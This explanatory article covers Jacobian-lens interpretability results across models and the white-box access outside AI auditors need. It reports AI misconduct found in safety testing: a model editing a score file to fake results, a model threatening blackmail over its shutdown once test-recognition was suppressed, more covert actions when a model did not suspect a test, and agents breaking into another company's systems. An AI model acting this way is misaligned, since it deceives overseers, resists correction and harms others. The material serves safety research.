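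DeepMind has already trained the suite for Gemma 3 and released it for free, so a researcher studying that family can try it with little effort. If she wants to detect a known property, she should also train a linear probe on the same activations, since this takes little extra work and may well do better. For a family with no suite, it makes sense to start with the probe.

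## If the same analysis runs on another model, does the finding carry over?

Researchers have to retrain a sparse autoencoder for each model, but a conclusion about one model might still hold for another. The best-documented test involves the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026 along with some large claims about its Claude models. Outsiders soon fitted the lens to models from several other families. They reproduced many of the basic readings but did not reproduce some of the stronger claims. On GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens, which it is meant to improve on.

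### How the Jacobian lens works

The logit lens assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) translate the intermediate vector into the last layer's coordinates before decoding it. They measure how a small change to the stream at one layer would, on average, change the stream at the end:

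J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. The average runs over many prompts, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. The derivative is a Jacobian matrix, whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final vector for each unit of change in coordinate j of the current one. The lens multiplies by this matrix and then decodes as usual:

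lens(h) = unembed(J_ℓ h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the output matrix. If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts removes effects that depend on one particular text. Including later positions lets the lens show words the model might use several tokens further on.

J must be fitted for each model because it summarizes what that model's remaining layers do. Suppose a model has a stream of width 2, and its output matrix uses the first coordinate as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "eight". At some middle layer the stream is (0.2, 3), and the later layers on average swap the two coordinates. Ignoring normalization, the logit lens ranks "eight" first with a score of 3. The J-lens swaps the coordinates before decoding, so it ranks "spider" first. In another model, the later layers might leave the coordinates alone, and applying the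 first model's J there would rank the two words in the wrong order.

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass, the step that computes derivatives in training, for each coordinate of the stream. A model of width 4,096 therefore needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, and the result is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on 10 sequences was enough to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

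### The claims about Claude

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be formed by adding a few of these directions together. They argue that it resembles the "global workspace" of a neuroscientific theory, in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and reasoning. Claude can report concepts in its J-space, instructions can put concepts there, and intermediate steps of reasoning pass through it. Different tasks can use the same concept, while much routine processing works without the J-space. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the paper, gives an example in which Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a systematic test of swaps such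 as "France" for "China", the answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

### Code and fitted lenses for other models

Outsiders can't rerun the Claude experiments, but Anthropic released its code as *jacobian-lens*, which fits the Jacobian lens to open-weight models. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code. According to the documentation, about 100 prompts are enough to fit a usable lens.

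Four days after the release, Lin and Chanin (2026) reported in *Welcome to the J-Space* that Neuronpedia had an interface for 12 models and fitted lenses for 36, the largest being Llama 70B. On smaller models, swaps easily overshot, so users had to apply them at fewer layers. Others have also published lenses. *jspace lenses* covers five models, including two from the Gemma 4 family, and lists the number of prompts and the exact weight revision used for each lens.

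The tutorial repeats the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, using Neuronpedia's lens. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" became visible only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" appeared at layer 29. This is one prompt with a known answer, but the result matches the pattern Gurnee and colleagues describe.

TransformerLens now has its own implementation, which can load lenses fitted with Anthropic's code. It records which layer each lens translates to, so that it can reject any lens that doesn't target the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues' default for Sonnet 4.5 targets the second-to-last layer, because including the final layer sometimes added noise. Two files in the same format can therefore hold matrices for different target layers.

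### Results on Qwen and Gemma

Anthropic gave an early draft to several outside experts, whose responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One response is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts.

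| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Grouping layers by similarity | Similar bands, but less clean |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, but relevant words ranked fairly high |
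| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer beat swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts word association as a success because his dataset accepted only one answer per prompt. That is reasonable, but his judgment is weaker evidence than a good score would be, because he made it after looking at examples.

The two-step questions are a more serious problem. If the model works out "France" on the way to "Paris", then swapping "France" early on should change the answer more than swapping "Paris" does. This happened on Claude, but on Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have a simple linear relation inside the model. Changing one would then partly change the other, and the experiment couldn't show whether the model reasons in steps. For poetry and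 arithmetic, he suggests his team may have made a mistake or Qwen may be too weak.

The lens took little work to make. A coding agent did most of it well from the paper alone, although Nanda recommends checking such work. His team also tried a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took about an hour for four prompts on eight H200 GPUs. The results looked reasonable, but the team didn't check them closely.

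*JLence* is a separate reproduction that its developer wrote from a description of the method and ran on a single Mac. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. By the developer's count, five of six headline findings reproduced, though one of these rests on anecdotes about what a model "wants" or "fears".

The clearest success came from a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" reached the top of the J-lens reading at layer 25, six layers earlier than with the logit lens, and "France" ranked close below it.

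The developer also swapped "France" for "China", and the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. Prompts about Germany were the control, since the edit shouldn't affect them. The control held on Qwen2.5-7B, where "Beijing" got a probability of about 0.5% as Germany's capital. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B it got 72%, so the edit there seems to have replaced European countries in general. The control also failed on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, but size alone can't explain the pattern because the largest model failed too.

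The sixth finding, selectivity, didn't reproduce on any model. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude, the model named the wrong language but kept writing in Spanish. In *JLence*, the same kind of edit also changed the continuation to French. The developer then removed 40 directions associated with the J-space from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and compared this with removing 40 random directions.

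| | J-space directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Fall in routine abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

If reasoning depended specifically on the J-space, the first row should show a much larger difference. *JLence* attributes the failure to the models' size and to a difference in method. Gurnee and colleagues choose the active directions separately for each input, whereas this test removed the same 40 directions for every input. The developer had also tried choosing directions for each input on the Qwen models, without success, but used a simpler selection procedure than Gurnee and colleagues did.

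### The failure on GPT-2

The J-lens failed most clearly on GPT-2. An independent experimenter fitted lenses to the small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) versions, then used 60 new prompts to measure how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested on the small model and at 22 of 23 on the medium one, where the J-lens was ahead by one rank at the remaining layer. In the small model's early layers, the J-lens typically ranked the predicted token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd.

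The first lenses used only 30 sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original work. Refitting on 150 made almost no difference.

A second test measured the probability that each lens gave to the tokens one to five places further ahead. This should favour the J-lens, because J includes effects on later positions. On the small model, the J-lens was behind by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability. On the medium model, the J-lens was behind by 5 to 7 nats.

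A simple bug probably doesn't explain this. With J set to the identity, the code gave exactly the logit lens's results, and its derivatives matched a numerical check to within one millionth.

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis, also found that the raw lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting GPT-2 medium's next token. It attributes this to a few directions that favour punctuation and grammatical words, and that J amplifies about ten times as much as the rest of the stream. It proposes replacing J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number, which improved the match at every layer. At layer 12, the corrected lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

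Part of that improvement is automatic. As λ grows, J + λI becomes almost a multiple of the identity, and the normalization cancels the multiple, so the J-lens turns into the logit lens. The J-lens therefore has to score higher than the logit lens to show that J contributes something useful. The difference at layer 12 is small, and some samples in the analysis had only 32 items.

### Does next-token rank test the claim?

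Gurnee and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on Claude, and the J-lens did worse there too. Through most of the network, it matched the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens did. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they designed the lens to show intermediate concepts. If "spider" ranks first and "eight" ranks 500th halfway through the spider question, the lens has done what they say it does but scores badly on next-token rank.

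The J-lens paper compares its method with the logit lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out an intermediate word, known to the researchers, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The test checks whether each lens ranks that word among its top k tokens at any layer, for a range of values of k. On Claude, the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets, modestly on two and by a large margin on four. It also did better in interventions on two-step questions, where removing its direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction.

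Doing worse on next-token rank is therefore no evidence against the claim, and GPT-2 resembles Claude on this measure. But the experiment also didn't show that the lens finds intermediate concepts in GPT-2.

The test on later tokens is harder to dismiss, because a method that shows what a model is disposed to say shouldn't do thousands of times worse than the logit lens. Some gap is understandable, since J measures the effect of a small push averaged over many texts and doesn't forecast the next five words, most of which will be common ones such as "the".

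A fair test on GPT-2 would use prompts whose intermediate steps are known. Nanda advises choosing questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, which may be impossible with GPT-2 small. If the model can't answer the spider question, there may be no "spider" step for any lens to detect.

### Scale, data, metric or family

The metric is only one possible reason for the GPT-2 result.

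| Explanation | Evidence for it | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The J-lens did better on Qwen2.5-7B than on the 1.5B model | GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters |
| Fitting data | Leaving out early positions helped a great deal | More sequences, with those positions left out |
| Metric | The J-lens loses on next-token rank on Claude too | Known intermediates |
| Family | The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 | A GPT-Neo model of similar size |

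The evidence that scale matters comes from *JLence*, which recorded how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the logit lens matched at least as often as the J-lens. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. But the J-lens falls behind again on Claude, which doesn't fit a simple trend with size. Which lens matches more often may depend on the model's design or training as much as on its size.

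The amount of fitting data seems a weak explanation, because increasing it from 30 sequences to 150 changed little. The choice of positions matters more. Tokens at the start of a text often have extreme activations, which can dominate the average. When the GPT-2 experimenter left out the first 32 positions, the J-lens's average rank in the early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens.

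Model family may also matter, because Belrose and colleagues had found that the logit lens gave sensible results on GPT-2 but failed on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. If GPT-2's middle layers already use nearly the same coordinates as its last layer, translating between them has little to correct and can only add error. No experiment so far separates the effect of family from that of scale, because the GPT-2 models tested were also the smallest.

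TransformerLens's tests account for differences between model families. They check each lens using kurtosis, which measures how far a few large values stand out from the rest. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens get strong scores and thousands get almost none. For example, ninety-nine zeros and a single 1 have an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with 0 for a bell curve. The test checks for a rise in the middle layers relative to the same model's early layers, because absolute levels differ between families. It also runs the logit lens through the same code to check that the rise is specific to the J-lens.

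GPT-2 small serves as a negative control, a model on which the rise shouldn't appear. Including it guards against a test that every model passes. The developers therefore expect the J-lens to behave differently on this model, even with code they trust.

### Matching latents between models

Each J-lens direction corresponds to a token, so a researcher can look up "spider" in both Gemma and Qwen. Latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have only index numbers, and latent 3,000 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 3,000 in another. To check whether a latent recurs, a researcher must first decide what counts as a match. The same question came up earlier for individual neurons, as in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024).

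The simplest case is two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model with different random seeds. Their decoder directions share coordinates, so a researcher can compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The numbers below are invented.

| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 | Latent B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Latent A2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
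| Latent A3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

If any partner above 0.7 counts as a match, all three latents in A recur. But A2 and A3 share a partner, which can happen when one SAE splits a concept that the other keeps whole. If each latent needs its own partner, only two recur, and with a threshold of 0.9 only one does. A reported percentage of recurring latents is therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule and the threshold.

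A similarity score also needs a baseline. Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given latent would have a cosine of only about 0.07, but directions from a real model aren't random. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compares the J matrices of AI2's Olmo model at different points in its training. The untrained model scored 0.509 against the finished one because each layer adds to the stream, so part of every vector reaches the end unchanged whatever the weights are. Subtracting that part reduced the score to 0.008.

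Cosine similarity between decoder directions is meaningless when the SAEs were trained on different models. One alternative is to run both models on the same text and correlate when their latents fire. This requires aligning the tokens, which is difficult when the tokenizers differ. Rare latents are also a problem because one that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires only about ten times in a million, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

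Another option is to learn a linear map between the models, as Chen and colleagues did to convert an SAE from one model to another. The researcher runs both models on the same text, collects activations x from the first and y from the second, and finds the matrix M and offset b that minimize the sum of ‖Mx + b − y‖². A latent with direction d in the first model should then have direction Md in the second.

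At a width of 4,096, such a map can fit 4,097 pairs of activations perfectly, even if they are shuffled so that the two activations in each pair come from different texts. So its accuracy on the data used to fit it proves little. The map has to work on new text, and do much better there than a map fitted to shuffled pairs.

Even an accurate map may rely on correlation. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is also a learned linear map, from each layer of a model to its final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that on Claude it often gave the eventual answer instead of the intermediate concept. A map between two models could similarly turn "France" in one into "Paris" in the other because the two words occur together. A stronger test is to patch the mapped direction into the second model and see whether its output changes as the first model's did.

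Crosscoders avoid separate matching because both models share one dictionary. A latent whose direction has almost zero length in one model appears to be unique to the other, but the training penalty alone can produce a near-zero length. Suppose a latent's target length is 2 in a chat model and 0.4 in its base model, and the loss for each is (target − length)² + length. The loss is lowest at lengths of 1.5 and 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model uses it weakly. Minder and colleagues study artifacts of this kind in crosscoders.

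### How to read a failed rerun

A failed rerun can result from a tool error, a poor fit or a real difference between the models. It makes sense to check for tool errors first, because they are common and often invisible. The developer of the Olmo lenses made four mistakes before getting the method right, and every faulty version gave plausible numbers:

- It recorded the stream entering a block instead of the one leaving it.
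- It aimed at the last layer, whereas the published lens used for comparison aimed at the one before.
- It included the final position of each text, which distorts the average.
- It pooled all positions together, which gave long prompts too much weight.

The developer found the errors only by trying to reproduce a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B. The first mistake gave a cosine of 0.96 with the correct matrix, and the corrected code reached 0.998. On Olmo, two lenses fitted to separate sets of 25 prompts agreed at 0.987, so if Qwen varies about as much, 0.96 was a sign of an error, even though it looks like random variation. By that standard, the agreement of 0.66 to 0.98 that *jspace-lenses* reports between its own lens and Neuronpedia's for a small Pythia model is too wide a range to show that the two implementations match.

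A setting that suits one model can also be wrong for another. *JLence* sometimes estimates the effect of J by changing the activations slightly and measuring the result. A step of 0.01 worked on the smaller models but gave a 7% error on Gemma 2 9B, because rounding errors grow with the size of the activations. A step of 0.1 reduced the error to 0.5%.

A researcher can check for a poor fit by fitting the lens twice on different prompts and comparing the results. If the two fits disagree, more data should help. On GPT-2 medium, the estimation error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so a lens can be adequate in late layers but unreliable in early ones. If the two fits agree and the lens still fails, more data of the same kind won't fix it. The average itself may be a bad summary, as with the extreme activations at the start of each text.

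Any remaining difference between the models may be real, but it can come from something as simple as their vocabularies. Nanda's team found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's J-lens readings for puns, poems and other ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize a pun. The team suspects that English-centred models have similar representations. But the J-lens can only identify concepts that fit in one token, and English has no single token for that phrase. A J-lens search on Llama could therefore miss the representation even if Llama has it.

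The selectivity result on Gemma 2 is still ambiguous because both the model and the method differed from the original study. Repeating the test on the same Gemma model with Gurnee and colleagues' way of choosing directions could settle part of the question. If removing those directions still harmed reasoning no more than removing random ones, the method would no longer plausibly explain the result, and selectivity would look like a property of Claude that Gemma 2 lacks.

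## What do closed weights prevent, and what access would allow it?

Anyone with a good graphics card can repeat the selectivity test on Gemma 2, but only Anthropic can repeat it on Claude. TransformerLens and nnsight need either the model's weights or a server that holds them and runs the researcher's code. Developers of closed-weight models offer the public neither, selling only text and sometimes a few probabilities. There are several levels of access between those outputs and a copy of the weights, and some white-box analyses need much less than a copy.

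### A ladder of access

From "Reading activations" down, each row of the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Logit lens | Probing | SAE training | Activation patching | J-lens fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Token probabilities | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reading activations | Yes | Yes | Yes, in bulk | No | No |
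| Changing activations | Yes | Yes | Yes, in bulk | Yes | Yes, slowly |
| Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes, in bulk | Yes | Yes |
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Token probabilities would let a researcher measure the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" in the Colosseum experiment, but she still couldn't make the patch being tested. With fine-tuning access, a user uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the user gets text from that copy. She never sees the new weights, but she can test whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back easily.

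A researcher needs only activations and labelled examples to train a probe. The logit lens requires activations, the final normalization and the output matrix W_U. The developer could apply the normalization and matrix on its own server, or the researcher could work out W_U. At each token position, she reads the normalized final vector x and the logits W_U x. Once she has as many linearly independent values of x as the residual stream has dimensions, she can solve for W_U. The same method recovers any linear layer with readable hooks on its input and output, so providing many hooks can leak weights.

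Training a sparse autoencoder requires the same kind of access, but to far more activations. DeepMind needed about 100 tebibytes of activations for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, which would take three weeks to download at 60 MB per second. In practice, the training has to run where the model is hosted.

Activation patching needs permission to change activations as well as read them. The same access is enough to fit a J-lens, but fitting is much slower without gradients. With gradients, one backward pass gives one row of each layer's Jacobian matrix. Without them, the researcher adds a small amount to one coordinate at every position of one layer and records how the final residual stream changes, which gives one column of that layer's matrix. For a model with 40 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, fitting on 100 prompts takes about 410,000 backward passes with gradients and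 over 16 million forward passes without.

With full weights, researchers can also apply weight processing and study matrices without running any text. A researcher who has downloaded Llama can still rerun her analysis in ten years, whereas access through a developer ends when the developer retires the model.

### What developers do with their own models

Developers have all of this access to their own models, and Anthropic publishes some of what it finds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the J-lens showed "manipulation".

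In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never threatens blackmail in this scenario, but the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model began writing. When the researchers switched off the directions for these and similar words, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognizing a test. An outsider with access only to the text would have seen the model pass, but not this evidence about why.

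*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, cites similar results from Anthropic. When Anthropic suppressed internal directions related to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. On Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used probes and an activation verbalizer to look for test awareness that the model didn't mention. It found signs of this 6.5% of the time, while the model voiced a suspicion 0.8% of the time.

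Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 6.5% figure without access to the model's activations. Probes and verbalizers can both raise false alarms. If the true rate were 1%, a tool that caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest would give a rate of 6.5%. An outsider with access to activations could estimate the false-alarm rate by running the same tools on ordinary conversations that weren't tests. Anthropic may well have done this, but readers can't verify the result.

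Outside researchers study test awareness on models whose weights they can access. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for instance, trains linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Such work can show that a method is sound, but not whether Anthropic applied it correctly to Mythos Preview or what the same probe would detect in that model.

### How good a substitute is an open-weight model?

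In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged about four months behind the best closed ones. Some open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, are also very large. So a researcher might expect to learn most of what she wants to know about a closed model by waiting a few months and studying an open one.

However, the lag is in capability scores, which depend only on outputs. One model may answer the spider question by first representing "spider", and another by recalling a memorized phrase about webs and legs. Both would score as correct, but replacing the internal representation of "spider" with "ant" would change only the first model's answer. The J-lens results suggest such differences between Claude and Gemma 2, though nobody has separated the effect of the model from that of the method.

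Internal structure may also change with size. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* discusses an argument by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, that most neurons in larger language models have one central concept. Much of the field believes that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for this, which came from early models. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. Mowshowitz cautions that this isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 1.7%, and that some interpretability researchers were much less excited than the headlines suggested. If Cammarata is right, small open models are a poor guide to large closed ones, and researchers would learn more about those from large open models.

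But few researchers have enough GPU memory to run the largest open models. Even a company like Goodfire tests new methods on much smaller ones. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire uses signals from inside a model to penalize cheating during training, but has tried this only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Someone working on a 70-billion-parameter Llama is much more than four months behind the frontier.

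A closed model also has behaviour that comes from its own developer's training. For example, researchers cannot use scores on another model to determine whether Mythos Preview acts differently when it suspects a test.

An open model can be better than the real target for checking a method, because a researcher can train a hidden goal into it and see whether her tool finds that goal. Anthropic did this with a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's replies, but nothing similar on an unmodified model. Researchers outside Anthropic can run the same experiment on Llama.

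### Do audits need internal access?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that closed weights prevent rigorous audits. Access to weights, activations and gradients lets an auditor attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. For example, an auditor looking for a prompt that makes the model misbehave can use gradients to estimate which changes to the text would help, whereas a black-box auditor has to try them one by one. Its authors include David Bau, who wrote the NDIF memo, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Both would have a role in the kind of auditing the paper recommends, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

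Some people who work on audits disagree. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) is a reply by mathbabe, who audits algorithms from the outside for a living. She had hoped to learn what more she could do with deeper access but was unimpressed, and she blamed academics for writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works the same way on any architecture, carries fewer risks than stronger access and, according to the paper, gives results guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

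That guarantee holds for a system that scores loan applications, because it scores an auditor's application the same way as anyone else's. It may not hold for a language model that recognizes a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this on OpenAI's o3 by editing its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box audit of o3 would therefore have understated how often it takes covert actions when it doesn't suspect a test.

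This experiment rewrote the model's reasoning and didn't use activations, so an evaluator can correct for some test awareness without white-box access. But if a model never writes down its suspicion, there is no text to edit, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* points out that asking the model whether it is in a test reveals the test. Evaluators need activations or an equivalent to address unwritten suspicion.

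Apollo Research recommends giving outside evaluators raw chains of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with weaker safeguards and intermediate activations. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested without seeing the steering directions used. Its most useful proposal is probably parity, under which outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. Under that rule, an outsider checking Anthropic's experiments on Mythos Preview would by default get access equivalent to what Anthropic used for them.

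### Theft, trade secrets, misuse and cost

A frontier model's weights are among its developer's most valuable property, and an evaluator who copied them could take the whole model. Structured access, which Bucknall and Trager proposed in 2023, lets researchers run experiments without receiving the weights. They submit an experiment, the developer or a host runs it, and they get only the results. Bau presents nnsight and NDIF as a way to do this for closed models, either on the developer's servers or with a neutral host that doesn't compete with the developer.

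Bau also proposes limiting how much data can leave the server. If all users together could download 10 GB a day, copying the 2,000 GB of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 200 days, giving a watchful provider time to notice. Most patching experiments would fit easily within the limit because they return few numbers. The limit also covers a thief who solves for the matrices from activations, because the thief would still have to download the result. It would rule out downloading activations to train an SAE, since the 100 tebibytes of activations are about 55 times the size of the model. The SAE would have to be trained on the server, which needs more of the developer's computing time.

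Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a summary of the paper by Casper and colleagues, suggests that evaluators could work with weights in a secure room or run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy them. It notes that the cybersecurity field has solved similar problems.

Limits on downloads protect trade secrets much less well, because a secret can be very small. For a closed model, even the weightless version that nnsight loads first would reveal the number of layers, the width of the residual stream and the number of experts before the researcher had run anything. The developer could hide its own module names behind an architecture adapter and expose only common hook points. But this would make the analysis less reliable, because a researcher might not know that a block runs attention and the MLP in parallel, or that a norm follows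 each of them, and she would make the silent errors those designs cause.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports on negotiations over the same problem in October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working in their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. One person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

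Misuse is another worry, since someone who can suppress a model's test awareness can try to suppress its refusals too. Structured access has an advantage over open release because a host can close a misuser's account. As an example of the risk of open release, Bau cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children after its developer released the parameters. The company couldn't recall the copies.

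Computing costs look manageable. At the rate Nanda's team reported for its largest Qwen model, fitting a J-lens on 100 prompts would take about 25 hours on eight H200 GPUs. Engineers' time may cost more, because they have to add hooks to the developer's own code and make them safe for outside users. But developers would have earlier work to build on, since Anthropic had an internal tool, Garcon, for its own staff in 2021. A service for outsiders would need tighter limits than Garcon's, such as the approved list of operations in NDIF's original design.

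### What outside evaluators have received

Until recently, the access outside evaluators got was mostly early access to a model they could query. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers, and said that outside assessors of o3 received early checkpoints and the final release candidates. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* judged that such evaluators lacked the time and access for rigorous tests.

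The timing of access matters as well as its depth. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

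OpenAI let outsiders investigate afterwards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from another organization spent six days on site. They were reconstructing what the agents had done, which is a different task from examining a model's activations. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as less reliable than human researchers.

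In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators at Anthropic could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already had a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against commercial ties of that kind.

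On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Employee-like access might or might not include activations, which Anthropic's interpretability researchers use every day but many other employees never use.

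OpenAI's arrangements are more specific. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. The table combines OpenAI's description, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with details from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

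| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers? | Queries to intermediate checkpoints; relevant code and data; reasoning and rewards from training runs |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples from that run's checkpoints; transcripts; monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Queries to a handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents |
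| Goodfire | Can interpretability help to monitor and debug training? | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's own platform |

OpenAI's general description of the programme includes "model checkpoints", which are saved sets of weights. But the terms for METR and Apollo Research refer to sampling or querying checkpoints, which means sending prompts and reading the replies. That is text access on the ladder, although it includes models and reasoning that the public never sees.

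Of the assessors, only Goodfire clearly gets white-box access. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a Chinese news report on Goodfire's announcement, says the company will have deep access to OpenAI's models and systems, including internal signals during training. Goodfire is also the assessor least like an auditor. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The same report, citing The Information, says OpenAI had earlier discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. It may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it wouldn't give an outsider an independent check on a white-box claim in an OpenAI system card.

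Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, using devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the work, and it must approve each person. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, such as access to activations, and its public report will list what OpenAI granted or refused. But OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

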